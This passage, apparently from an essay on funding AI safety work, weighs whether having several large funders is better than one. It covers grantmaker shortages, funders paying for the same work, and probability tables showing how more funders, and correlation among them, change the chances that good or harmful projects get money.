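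He considers a field too concentrated if no other funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter. A second large funder solves this problem only for the groups it is willing to support. He thinks only the co-founders of AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and the trust that helps to govern Anthropic could match Good Ventures. They might keep an alignment research group going if Coefficient Giving withdrew, but they have less reason to rescue a campaign to halt AI development.

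The new funder would also need about 33 grantmakers to give away $1 billion a year, if each directed $30 million. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and every one who moves from Coefficient Giving leaves a gap there. The adviser suggests looking outside the field and notes that about 260,000 aid workers have recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to run a grant programme, but few could judge a proof about AI alignment. He accepts that new foundations would probably make worse grants at first.

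New funders add less independent judgement if they hire people who already advise existing funders. Even small programmes share staff. According to *Find funding fast*, another programme for small AI safety grants recruited three of Manifund's regranters as reviewers.

Two funders may also pay for the same thing. Suppose the value of each extra dollar to a group falls linearly, reaching zero once the group has $2 million, and two funders each give it $1 million without knowing about the other. The second million does a third as much good as the first. Lightcone Commons avoids this by having its funders share the cost, but large foundations that work separately have to spend time comparing plans to avoid it.

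### More chances for good and bad projects

The hardest drawback to avoid is the unilateralist's curse. If each of five independent funders wrongly approves a harmful project 10% of the time, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But having five funders helps good projects too. If each rejects a good project half the time, all five will reject it only 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%.

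| Independent funders | Chance that a good project gets money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 79% |

Doubling the size of one funder leaves a good project's and a harmful project's chances of funding as they are in the first row. Adding a second funder raises a good project's chances by 25 percentage points and a harmful one's by 9. A fourth funder raises them by about 6 and 7 points, respectively. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, and the harm is as large as the good, the third funder is the last one worth adding. If harmful proposals are ten times rarer, the seventh is the last one worth adding.

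These figures support the adviser's proposal for two large funders more than a field with dozens. He expects fewer than fifteen large funders, because there isn't enough money for more, and he argues that a handful of professional ones would be safer than hundreds. But with fifteen independent funders, a harmful project would still have a 79% chance of being funded.

Real funders read the same arguments and talk to the same people, which weakens both effects. Suppose all five funders rely on the same advice and reach the same verdict half the time, and decide independently the other half. The correlation between any two verdicts is then 0.5.

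| Correlation between the five funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

When new funders hire from the same pool as existing ones, their judgments are more correlated, which makes the new funders both less useful and less dangerous. With a correlation of 1, five funders would approve exactly the same projects as one.

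The field would do best if funders agreed about which projects were harmful but judged everything else independently. The adviser proposes that they consult each other before making risky grants, arguing that a lone funder has no peer who can talk it out of a mistake. If funders share their worries and each one that would have supported a harmful project changes its mind half the time, the chance that at least one of the five funds it falls from 41% to 23%. But if mistaken warnings also lead each funder that would have supported a good project to reject it a fifth of the time, the chance that all five reject it rises from 3% to 8%.
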